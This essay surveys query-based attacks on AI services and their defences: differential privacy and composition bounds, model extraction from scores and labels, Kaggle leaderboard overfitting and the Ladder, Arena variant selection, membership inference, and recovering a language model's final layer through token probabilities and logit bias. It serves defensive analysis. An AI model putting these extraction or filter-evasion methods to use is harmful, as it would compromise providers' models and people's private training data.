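For a database of a million people, √n is 1,000, or 0.1% of the database. Most statisticians would hardly notice an error of that size. If the million people are a random sample from a larger population and about half of them have the condition, chance alone gives the count a standard deviation of 500, so the usual 95% margin is about plus or minus 980 before any noise is added. A researcher estimating how common the condition is in the larger population already has to accept that sampling error.

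The noise is larger relative to sampling error when the group is small. If a researcher asks about 2,000 people with a rare disease, the sampling error is about 22 people, and noise of 1,000 would make the answer worthless. The noise has to be large enough to protect the whole database against all the questions anyone may ask, however small the group in any one question.

A large count can be off by 1,000 and still be useful, but an AI customer who wants one correct label, such as a doctor with a scan, can't tolerate any error because a label is either right or wrong.

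Some kinds of question need much less noise. In a histogram, for instance, each person counts towards only one bar, so a database can protect people with errors far below √n. The attack needs questions that overlap in many different ways, and an AI service that accepts any input leaves the attacker free to ask them.

Noise above the limit may also give little privacy. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes a database that discards a random half of its records and answers from the rest, with a sampling error of about √n. No attacker could recover three-quarters of the bits, because half of them are gone, but the database may reveal everything about the people who remain. Because of examples like this, computer scientists wanted a definition of privacy that did not depend on a particular attack.

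### Differential privacy and composition

The definition they settled on is differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006. Let x and y be any two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the randomized method that produces the answers. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every possible output q,

P[M(x) = q] ≤ e^ε · P[M(y) = q]

If ε is 0, the output is equally likely with or without the person's data, so it reveals nothing about them. Dwork and colleagues suggest treating ε as a small constant no larger than 1. At ε = 0.01, changing one person's data can make an output at most about 1% more likely.

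A simple way to achieve this for a yes/no secret is to answer truthfully with probability 50.25% and falsely with probability 49.75%. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.01, or e^0.01. An attacker learns almost nothing from one such answer, but the database may have to give thousands of them.

Privacy loss accumulates over many answers, which is called composition. Under the simplest composition rule, k answers that each satisfy ε-differential privacy together satisfy kε-differential privacy. For 10,000 answers at ε = 0.01, the total is 100. This guarantee provides practically no protection, because it allows a change to one record to multiply the probability of an output by up to e^100, or about 10⁴³.

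A better bound allows a small probability δ outside the guarantee. Formally, it adds δ to the right-hand side of the definition. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard form of this advanced bound, from earlier work by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan:

total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

With k = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is about 1.0 and the second about 5.3, for a total of about 6.3.

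Simple addition gives 100 rather than 6.3 because it allows for the case where all 10,000 answers point the same way, which essentially never happens. If each answer has a 50.25% chance of being true, 5,025 are true on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so an attacker who takes the majority is right about 69% of the time. The table shows the results for other numbers of answers, for an attacker who starts at even odds.

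| Answers at ε = 0.01 | Simple addition | Advanced bound, δ = 10⁻⁶ | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 27 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 153 | over 99.999% |

A total of 6.3 is still a weak guarantee. It lets an attacker's odds rise by a factor of about 520, so in the worst case an attacker who starts at 50% could become 99.8% sure, while one who starts at one in a million could reach only about one in 1,900. As with the bounds on bits, the result depends heavily on what the attacker already knows.

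A better proof can't preserve the privacy guarantee once a system has given enough answers. Kairouz and colleagues worked out exactly how far privacy can degrade over k answers and constructed methods whose privacy degrades that far. Later researchers have found tighter bounds by assuming more about each answer. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026), for instance, describes results that improve on the earlier bound when every answer also satisfies a second privacy condition.

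These theorems would suit a company that faces an unknown attacker, because they hold whatever the attacker knows beforehand and even if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. This protection requires more noise or fewer answers. Dwork and colleagues give a formula for Gaussian noise, using a related definition of privacy. It implies that a database of a million people can answer 20,000 counting questions with noise of 1,000 people each, and no test for whether one person's data is in the database will be right more than 53% of the time both when it is and when it isn't. Ten times as much noise, 10,000 people or 1% of the database, allows a hundred times as many questions, or two million.

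### What is one record in a model?

To use differential privacy, an AI company must first decide whether to hide a change in a training example, in a model parameter, or in the decision near one input.

Most of the research concerns protecting training examples. A company adds noise while it trains the model, so that the finished model would have been almost equally likely without any one example. This guarantee also covers anything computed from the finished model, so the company can answer any number of queries without weakening the guarantee. Even with a billion queries, an attacker learns hardly anything about a single patient in the training data.

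This does not hide the model, because the noise is added during training and the service then gives exact answers from the trained model. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a deliberately useless learning algorithm for logistic regression, which ignores the training data and sets every weight to zero. It has perfect differential privacy because no training example affects the result, yet an attacker can recover all the weights by solving a few equations. Likewise, removing one email from a useful spam filter's training data might not change the filter's cutoff, so hiding the email does not hide the cutoff.

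Tramèr and colleagues thought a better strategy would be to protect the parameters, so that no one could use a query to distinguish between models whose parameters were very close. They left open how to do this and what privacy budget it would need.

An attacker wants all the parameters, or at least a good approximation to them, but differential privacy weakens with the number of records that change together. If it hides one change at ε, it hides k changes only at kε. Suppose a company protects each of a classifier's 769 parameters at ε = 0.01 per query. Between two models that differ in all 769, the guarantee is only ε = 7.69, which allows a reply to be more than 2,000 times as likely under one model as under the other. The company could reduce ε until even completely different models gave nearly identical replies, but honest users pay for replies that depend on the model.

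The remaining option is to protect the decision near each input. Zheng, Ye and colleagues, in *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, define a zone around the decision boundary, which is where the classifier switches from one label to another. Outside the zone the service returns the true label. Inside it, the service flips the label with probability

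1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε)

and stores the reply, so that repeating a query does not produce a fresh one. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes an experiment with ε = 0.01 and gives the flipping probability as 0.48, but the formula gives 0.46. Either way, an honest user with a borderline case receives little better than a coin toss.

The definition Zheng and colleagues use only limits what someone can infer from two replies about whether the true labels match, not what a thousand replies reveal together. It therefore does not support their claim that the attacker cannot locate the boundary within the zone however many queries they make. At ε = 0.01, each reply is right about 53.5% of the time. An attacker who submits about 1,100 slightly different inputs from a small patch on one side of the boundary can take the majority label and be right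 99% of the time. The stored replies don't prevent this, because no input is an exact repeat. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) notes that in the method's own experiments the extraction rate came close to 90% when the attacker used many queries.

The value of ε is also misleading here. Under the ordinary definition, ε = 0.01 would require yes/no replies that are right only 50.25% of the time, and the same attacker would need about 216,000 of them. Some other relaxed versions of differential privacy have a more extreme problem. Protivash, Durrell and colleagues designed queries that revealed more about a dataset under these versions, even with a lot of noise, than with no protection. The countermeasures they considered either amounted to ordinary differential privacy or blocked only this attack.

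The 2023 survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* describes model copying as a threat that differential privacy was not originally intended to address. A company can still write a privacy definition that covers copying. But honest users ask about individual decisions, so the more completely a definition hides those decisions, the less useful the service is to them.

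### From secret bits to secret boundaries

The attacks carry over to AI services because copying a model is a form of learning. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) makes this link precise. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled so that it can learn from as few as possible. An algorithm that can invent its own examples can also be used to copy a model, with the service supplying the labels. So if such an algorithm provably learns a type of classifier from a certain number of labels, an attacker can copy a classifier of that type with the same number of queries.

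For a linear classifier with d features, the paper cites an algorithm that takes about 2d log(1/e) labels to produce a copy within a distance e of the true weights. Because the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/e, each tenfold reduction in e adds the same number of labels, about 3,500 if the logarithm is natural and d is 768.

Attackers need even fewer replies when each one contains more information. *HE-OFT* (2026), a study of models that run on encrypted data, recovered the final layer of a classifier perfectly from 769 replies that contained scores, but needed between 12,000 and 200,000 replies that contained only labels. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) considers services that explain a decision by returning the nearest input that would have received a different one, such as the most similar loan application that would have been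 approved. If the service measures straight-line distance, a single exact reply reveals the whole boundary of a linear classifier. The shortest path from a point to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the reply gives both the boundary's position and its direction. If the service measures distance in some other ways, such as by adding up the changes to each feature, the attacker needs one more reply than the number of features.

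Wrong answers increase the number of queries an attacker needs to copy a model, but by a limited amount. *HE-OFT* cites a theorem that if a service gives a wrong label with constant probability ρ below one half, the number of queries rises by a factor of at most 8/(1 − 2ρ)², times a logarithm. Without the logarithm, this bound is 12.5 when one label in ten is wrong, 200 when four in ten are wrong, and 20,000 when 49% are wrong.

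Tramèr and colleagues found that in 2016 Google charged at least 50 cents per thousand queries to a customer's model, so 200,000 labels would cost $100. Needing 200 times as many labels would raise the cost to $20,000, which somebody might pay for a valuable model. To raise the cost that much, the service would have to give wrong answers 40% of the time, and it would lose its honest customers before it deterred the attacker.

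These results are about simple classifiers and random errors. A large language model has far more unknowns, and an attacker who wants one input that gets past a filter does not need to find most of them. The theory is therefore a poor source of exact query counts for today's services, but it predicts how those counts should change when the service changes its answers.

### Four predictions

1. Many accurate answers reveal the target. If a service places no limit on queries and answers them accurately, attackers who combine the answers should get steadily closer to a copy of the model or an input that beats its filter. More detailed answers should reduce the number they need. The prediction would be wrong if a service gave accurate, detailed answers without limit and capable attackers stopped making progress well short of their goal.

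2. Protection weakens as queries accumulate. A defence that holds for 1,000 queries may fail at 100,000, so a success rate means little without the number of queries behind it. Fixed noise should stop an attacker from averaging the replies to one repeated query, but it should not stop one who varies the query. Evidence against this prediction would be an attack whose success rate stays flat as its query allowance grows by factors of ten, even though the attacker adapts to the defence.

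3. Noise raises the attacker's cost polynomially, without making the attack impossible. Where errors are random and independent, doubling the noise should multiply the necessary queries by about four. The cost should become unlimited only when the replies carry no signal at all, as when a yes/no label is wrong half the time. A defence would beat this prediction if a modest increase in noise made the attack thousands of times more expensive and honest users still got good answers.

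4. The cost to honest users depends on how far their needs differ from the attacker's. Noise should do little harm to people who want totals, or whose inputs lie far from a decision boundary. It should do the most harm to people with borderline cases, who are asking about the same inputs as the attacker. An average accuracy figure can hide this if borderline cases are rare, so a fair test would measure their accuracy separately.

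## Have these controls held back an optimizer before?

Machine-learning competitions are the closest thing to a solved case. On Kaggle, which has hosted them since 2010, contestants receive test examples without the correct labels, submit their models' predictions, and see a score, such as the percentage of labels they got right. The score should show how well a model would do on new examples, but it also reveals something about the hidden labels. Contestants who tune their submissions to the score can climb the rankings without improving their models. Statisticians call this overfitting to the test set.

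The contestant is in the attacker's position and uses the score as the optimization signal. With yes-or-no labels, each score is in effect an exact count over secret bits, much like the counts Dinur and Nissim's attacker requested from a database.

### Winning with random guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a contestant who submits many lists of random guesses. On 4,000 yes/no labels, a random list gets 50% right, give or take about 0.8 percentage points. The contestant discards every list that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of the rest, label by label. The remaining lists average about 50.6% correct, and the vote combines their small advantages. After 1,000 submissions, it should get about 61% of the labels right. On any other examples it would still get 50%, because the guesses are unrelated to the inputs.

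The contestant's advantage grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels, so quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles it. Kaggle limited how often contestants could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to hide differences of 0.8 points. Rounding to the nearest 1.6 points would not stop the attack either, according to Blum and Hardt's analysis.

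Kaggle's main protection is a second set of hidden labels. It computes the public scores on one part of the test set and the final ranking on another, which it keeps private until the contest ends. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) likewise recommends ranking contestants only on examples that nobody has received a score on. This keeps the final ranking fair, but the public scores can still mislead everyone during the contest. Some organizers also reuse a private set for years. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, and its organizers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

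### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the contestant's previous best:

1. The organizer chooses a margin, such as one percentage point.
2. When a submission arrives, the organizer computes its accuracy on the hidden labels.
3. If this beats the best score reported so far by more than the margin, the organizer rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and reports it as the new best.
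4. Otherwise, the organizer reports the old best score again.

A contestant whose best score is 80% would see 80% again after a submission that got 80.6% right, but 82% after one that got 81.7% right. The random-guessing attack depends on knowing which lists of guesses did slightly better than chance. Once one lucky list has set the best score, nearly all the others get the same reply, so the contestant can't tell which ones those are.

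The Ladder works because it can report only a few improvements, however many submissions it receives. With a margin of η, a score can rise about 1/η times before it reaches 100%. To record everything the contestant has seen, it is enough to list which submissions improved the score and what the new scores were. Blum and Hardt show that this takes at most

(1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η) bits

With a margin of five points, the feedback on 1,000 submissions takes about 360 bits to encode. Exact scores on 4,000 labels take about 12 bits each, or 12,000 bits for 1,000 submissions.

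As in the 2^B bound, a contestant whose transcript takes B bits could submit at most 2^B different models. For a model chosen in advance, the chance that its accuracy on n test examples differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). Multiplying these two numbers gives an upper bound on the chance that the error exceeds ε for at least one model the contestant could submit.

With a suitable margin, the error in the reported best score is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so the number of submissions, k, now matters only through its logarithm. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than √(log(k)/n), even if contestants choose all their submissions in advance.

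The guarantee is weak for a contest of ordinary size. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the proof guarantees only that the reported score is within about 22 percentage points of the true score, even with the best choice of margin. With a million labels, the bound is about 3.6 points. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder itself has a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. The guarantee also assumes one account per contestant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

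Blum and Hardt's experiments used a version of the Ladder that has no fixed margin and instead requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They generated 12,000 random labels, used 4,000 of them for the public score, and attacked both the Ladder and Kaggle's ordinary scoring. They strengthened the attack against the Ladder by keeping only the random lists that had raised the best score. Kaggle's scores quickly became misleading, while the Ladder's error stayed no larger than expected from the luckiest of the random lists.

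Blum and Hardt explain that each new best score makes the next one rarer by a constant factor, so k random lists produce only about log k improvements. The advantage from combining them is then at most proportional to √(log(k)/n). On that scaling, a contestant would need 100 million submissions to double the advantage gained from 100, compared with 400 under ordinary scoring. By withholding most of the answers, the Ladder gives much better protection than the polynomial protection one would expect from noise.

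Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, to see how much the Ladder would change the rankings of honest contestants. In the top ten, two submissions swapped places in the private ranking and three changed places in the public one. These changes were too small to matter statistically. Even on the private data, the leader was significantly better than only two of the other nine. The contest had shown little overfitting originally, so the rerun is evidence that the Ladder has little effect on honest rankings, but not that it protects a real contest. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is sometimes mild because an analyst who checks the test set only to see whether a new model scores well above the last one is already behaving as the Ladder would require.

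### The reusable holdout

Scientists and engineers have the same problem when they check their own work. They usually fit a model to a training set and then test it on a holdout, which is data they have set aside. If they use the holdout to choose between ideas, it gradually stops being an independent test. The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues on holdout reuse offers a method called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst may see all the training data and may ask for any average, such as a model's accuracy. Thresholdout then proceeds as follows:

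1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, such as four percentage points plus a little random noise, it returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout result with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

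An analyst who is not overfitting rarely uses any of the budget, because the training and holdout results agree. The noise makes the replies differentially private with respect to the holdout, which limits how closely an analyst can fit the holdout's peculiarities. The holdout has to grow with the logarithm of the number of questions and, for large budgets, roughly with the square root of the budget. A holdout of n examples can therefore support a number of questions exponential in n, provided the number of disagreements between training and holdout results grows more slowly than n².

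The theorem's constants are again impractically large. It requires about 1.7 million holdout examples to keep 1,000 answers within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with a budget of only one disagreement. Dwork and colleagues did not intend anyone to use these constants directly, and they added much less noise in their experiment.

In that experiment, the training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 attributes. All the attributes and labels were random, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The simulated analyst followed an ordinary procedure. It found attributes that were correlated with the label in both sets, selected the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and combined them by a vote. With an ordinary holdout, the resulting classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate. The procedure exploited the holdout as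 the random guesser did, although it wasn't designed to cheat. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, but its reported accuracy could be off by as much as the four-point threshold. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

### When every question needs an accurate answer

Both methods withhold most of the information in the holdout. A system that answers every question accurately can't do as well. Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman proved the first such result in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014). If an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, no computationally efficient method can stay accurate for more than about n³ questions on n samples. Steinke and Ullman lowered this limit to about n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False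 Discovery* (2014). That is essentially the true limit, because *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gives an efficient method, based on differential privacy, that answers nearly as many.

The proof borrows an idea from anti-piracy watermarking. A company that streams a television series can put a different watermark in each subscriber's copy. When a pirated episode appears, its watermark identifies a subscriber who leaked it, and the company cancels that subscription before the next episode. In the proof, the analyst is the company and the data records are the subscribers. Encryption prevents an efficient system from evaluating a question on any records except the ones it holds, so its answers gradually reveal which records those are. The analyst can then ask a question for which those records poorly represent the population.

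This worst-case result assumes that the analyst already knows the population and that a standard kind of secure encryption is possible. Each record must also contain enough detail that n samples cannot cover the possibilities. A system with unlimited computing power could answer exponentially many questions, but it loses that ability when each record has about n² attributes. For 4,000 records, n² is 16 million, though the theorem leaves out constant factors.

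The Ladder and Thresholdout avoid the limit because their guarantees are weaker. The Ladder guarantees accuracy only for the best score so far, and Thresholdout stops answering once the analyst has overfitted too often. An AI service could avoid the limit in the same way only if its customers didn't need an accurate answer to every question.

### Selection on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models now called Arena, shows what can happen without such controls. Visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model in private and published only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and ten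 from Google.

Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if nobody uses the scores to adapt anything. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to a leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

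*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the site's operator, LMArena, objects that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. It was, but a company that publishes only its best score will tend to pick one that noise has raised. Each copy's margin was about 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. LMArena estimates the error at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two estimates are compatible if LMArena assumed more votes per model, because more votes reduce the noise.

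LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. New votes do remove the part that comes from luck, as Kaggle's private labels do, but they don't remove an advantage that comes from fitting a model to the tastes of Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a company can learn more from the prompts than from the scores.

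Singh and colleagues asked for a strict limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and for the publication of every score. Arena chose to rely on new votes instead. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test multiple private variants and see the results. Arena labels a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. It may have a commercial reason to avoid a cap, since its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

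Benchmarks with fixed questions get no fresh votes to correct their scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, which had tested 173 models on 500 programming tasks. It estimates that the top score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high, simply because picking the highest of many noisy scores favors lucky ones. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. A Ladder with a one-point margin would have held back many of these new records until the combined gains reached the margin.

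Private variants would inflate such records further, but by less than the same number of unrelated models would, because versions of the same model make many of the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how similar they are.

### Which AI services resemble a contest?

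Contests are a favourable case for these controls because honest contestants need little feedback. A coarse score is enough to show whether a new model is clearly better than the old one, and the teams in the photo contest made only about nine submissions each. The Ladder withholds small score differences that contestants would be unwise to act on anyway.

The organizer also wants to show honest contestants how well their models would do on new examples, while the random guesser exploits the particular labels in the test set. The organizer can obscure those labels without hiding a model's real quality, and can collect new ones when repeated use makes the old set unreliable. An attacker on an AI service, however, is trying to learn about the same model that customers use. The company can keep a second filter in reserve, but attackers can start querying that filter as soon as the company deploys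 it.

The services most like a contest are those that judge occasional, finished pieces of work, such as an app store that screens for malicious software. An honest developer submits a few versions and mainly needs to know whether each one passed, so the store could withhold its risk scores and limit resubmissions without much inconvenience to honest developers. A spam filter can go further because only the recipient needs the decision, although spammers can still test messages by sending them to their own inboxes. Errors are more serious in these services than in a contest, because even one malicious app that passes review is a failure, while a contest score that is two points too high does little harm.

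A chatbot's safeguard shares part of this property if honest users seldom trigger it. Dwork and colleagues analyse a second method, SparseValidate, which answers yes/no checks and stops after a set number of failures. If an account may have 1,000 inputs checked but closes after five flags, there are at most 1,000⁵ possible sequences of verdicts. The user can therefore learn at most about 50 bits from the verdicts, instead of 1,000. This limit doesn't cover what the user learns from the text of the chatbot's answers.

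Most customers of AI services are less like the contestant, because they need an answer to each query. For example, a diagnostic service would be no use to a radiologist if it repeated its previous diagnosis unless the new scan was clearly worse.

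## Does rounding answers or hiding scores stop the search?

A service that has to answer every query can still give less detail by rounding its scores, or by hiding them and returning only a label. Either change is easy to make and applies to everyone, so the service doesn't have to work out which customers are attackers.

### What rounding removes

Suppose a spam filter gives a message a confidence score of 0.9137 for being spam. The table shows the reply at different levels of rounding, the scores that would produce the same reply, and the most information one reply could contain.

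| Decimal places | Reply | Possible confidence | Most information per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.9137 | 0.91365 to 0.91375 | 13.3 bits |
| Two | 0.91 | 0.905 to 0.915 | 6.7 bits |
| None | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 bit |

Rounding the score to a whole number leaves only a label, 1 for spam and 0 for anything else. Label-only access is therefore the extreme case of rounding.

Rounding to two decimals usually hides a change smaller than 0.01. If the reply was 0.91 and an attacker rewords the message so that the confidence falls to 0.9117, the reply is still 0.91. But even a tiny change shows if it crosses a rounding threshold. A rise from 0.9149 to 0.9151, for example, changes the reply from 0.91 to 0.92.

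When scores are rounded to steps of 0.01, a change of 0.002 in the true score crosses a rounding threshold about one time in five, and the reported score then moves by 0.01. Averaged over many different starting points, the reported change is still about 0.002. Rounding therefore works much like fixed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.003, and an attacker can average out the errors by varying the query. Some attackers can also change the input enough to move the score by more than the rounding step.

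Someone copying a model faces a similar loss of precision. In logistic regression, a confidence of 0.9137 means that the weighted sum of the features, plus the constant, is about 2.36. If the confidence is rounded to 0.91, the attacker learns only that this total is between 2.25 and 2.38, or, if only the label is returned, that it is positive. The attacker then has only approximate equations and needs more of them.

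### Copying models on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues tested both defences in 2016. They copied one Amazon model with 650 queries and another with 1,485 queries, for 15 cents. They also copied two decision trees on BigML, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. Each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested.

BigML already rounded its confidences to five decimal places, while Amazon gave 16 significant digits. To test whether coarser rounding would help, the researchers repeated their attack on multiclass logistic regressions, which choose between several labels. Rounding to five or four decimals made no difference. Rounding to three or two made the copies less accurate, but still far better than copies made from labels alone.

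Rounding worked better for some decision trees. A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests to an endpoint, called a leaf, which has its own label and confidence. An attacker can use the confidence to identify which leaf an input reached. Rounding gives several leaves the same confidence, and averaging doesn't help the attacker because a leaf always returns the same value. On two of the six classification trees in the study, the attack withstood rounding until the researchers rounded to two decimals. On the other four, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack.

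Regression trees predict a number instead of a label. The researchers tested one that predicted medical costs and one that predicted the price of bitcoin. In both trees, every leaf had a different combination of prediction and confidence. Rounding the confidence had no effect on the attack, because the prediction still identified the leaf. The service could round the predictions too, but its customers pay for those predictions, and rounding would make them less precise.

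Hiding the scores altogether made a larger difference. The table gives the average number of queries the researchers used to make a close copy.

| Type of model | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two labels | 41 | 2,050 |
| Logistic regression, several labels | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |

Neural network copies made from labels agreed with the originals on about 99.2% of test inputs, compared with over 99.9% for copies made from scores. For two-label models, a method that needed fewer labels reached 99% agreement with an average of 827.

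At Google's minimum price at the time, 260 replies with scores would have cost 13 cents, and 26,000 labels would have cost $13. That hundredfold increase might deter someone who wants a copy only to avoid paying for queries, and Tramèr and colleagues were unsure that copying a neural network from labels would save any money. But $13 is very little to someone who wants to get past a fraud detector.

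Besides returning scores, BigML answered queries with some features left blank, which also helped the researchers. Copying a tree trained on tax data took them 29,609 queries with this option and 101,057 without it. A service that hides its scores may therefore still help attackers through some other convenience.

### Was this record in the training data?

Statistical agencies worry most about individual records, and hiding scores protects those less than one might expect. A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on cancer patients, the answer could reveal that someone has cancer. Models tend to give higher confidence scores to examples from their training data, so early attacks relied on those scores.

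In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) inferred whether an input was in a model's training data without seeing scores, by estimating how much the input had to change before its label changed. In logistic regression, this distance contains the same information as the score, and they expected something similar in neural networks. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, the label-only attack was right 88.0% of the time and a score-based attack 88.1%. Much of this accuracy came from the model's mistakes. A simple rule that treats every misclassified photograph as absent from the training data was right 83.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

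MemGuard, a defence that alters the scores without changing which label scores highest, reduced the accuracy of the score-based attack from 86.1% to 50% on a dataset of shopping records. A label-only attack that used 10,000 queries was 87.4% accurate with or without MemGuard. The earlier evidence for MemGuard came from attacks that relied on the scores it changes.

Hiding scores did slow the attack. A score-based attack needs one query per record, whereas the label-only attack needed about 2,500 on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs. Those queries cost about 25 cents per record at the prices of the time. The defences that consistently helped were differentially private training and a strong penalty on large weights. Both changed the model itself and made it less accurate.

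These small models had overfitted their training data, which makes membership easier to detect. *OSLO* (2024) also notes that it is hard for label-only attacks to identify many members while keeping false positives rare. So an attack that is right 88% of the time overall may still fail to show that any particular person was in the data.

### One layer of a commercial language model

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary before it chooses the next one. In early 2024, OpenAI's interface showed customers the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to recover part of several OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

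The last layer of such a model converts a list of internal numbers into the token scores. If the list has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the scores can't all be independent. With enough accurate scores, an attacker can use linear algebra to find the length of the list, called the hidden dimension, and the layer's weights, up to an unknown linear transformation.

For OpenAI's ada model, finding the hidden dimension of 1,024 took fewer than two million queries and cost $1. Recovering the whole layer took fewer than 20 million queries and cost $4. Recovering the layer of the larger babbage model, which had a hidden dimension of 2,048, cost $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding the dimension cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that recovering the layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not extract them. OpenAI confirmed that all the dimensions were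 correct.

One layer is a small part of a language model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the other layers, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing this one. The attack also took millions of queries, whereas the 2016 attacks on small classifiers had often needed only hundreds. But no one had previously extracted precise information about a deployed language model's weights, and the attack used only replies that any customer could get.

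Hiding the token probabilities would not have prevented the attack, because the interface also had a setting called logit bias, which lets developers raise or lower the scores of particular tokens before the model picks one. Customers could use it to change the point at which one token overtakes another, and so learn about the scores just from which token the model picked. The best method needed a quarter of a query per score and matched the true scores to 23 bits when five probabilities were visible, compared with 3.7 queries and 18 bits when none were. Hiding the probabilities therefore raised the number of queries about fifteenfold, which is close to the roughly tenfold saving that Kaneko and Baldwin reported when a chatbot exposed more than its answers.

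OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) suggests that OpenAI relied on the remaining method being expensive enough to deter attackers. Removing logit bias would have been more effective, since no one knew how to recover the full scores without it. But developers use logit bias to block unwanted tokens and control the text, so removing it could have made the service much less useful.

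Carlini and colleagues proposed some less restrictive options. A provider could replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop the attack and preserve some legitimate uses. Or it could refuse any request that uses both logit bias and token probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive but leave each feature available on its own. OpenAI had already done something similar in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining token probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt.

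### What providers show now

Token probabilities have since become harder to get from the strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must not request them when the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so developers cannot get token probabilities from either. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra can answer without reasoning.

Google introduced token probabilities and then withdrew them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced that Gemini customers on Google's cloud platform could see the probability of each token and up to 20 alternatives. Developers later complained, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 had suddenly begun to reject such requests. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer,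 J_Kvt, asked whether this was a bug and was told that the system was working as intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return the probabilities.

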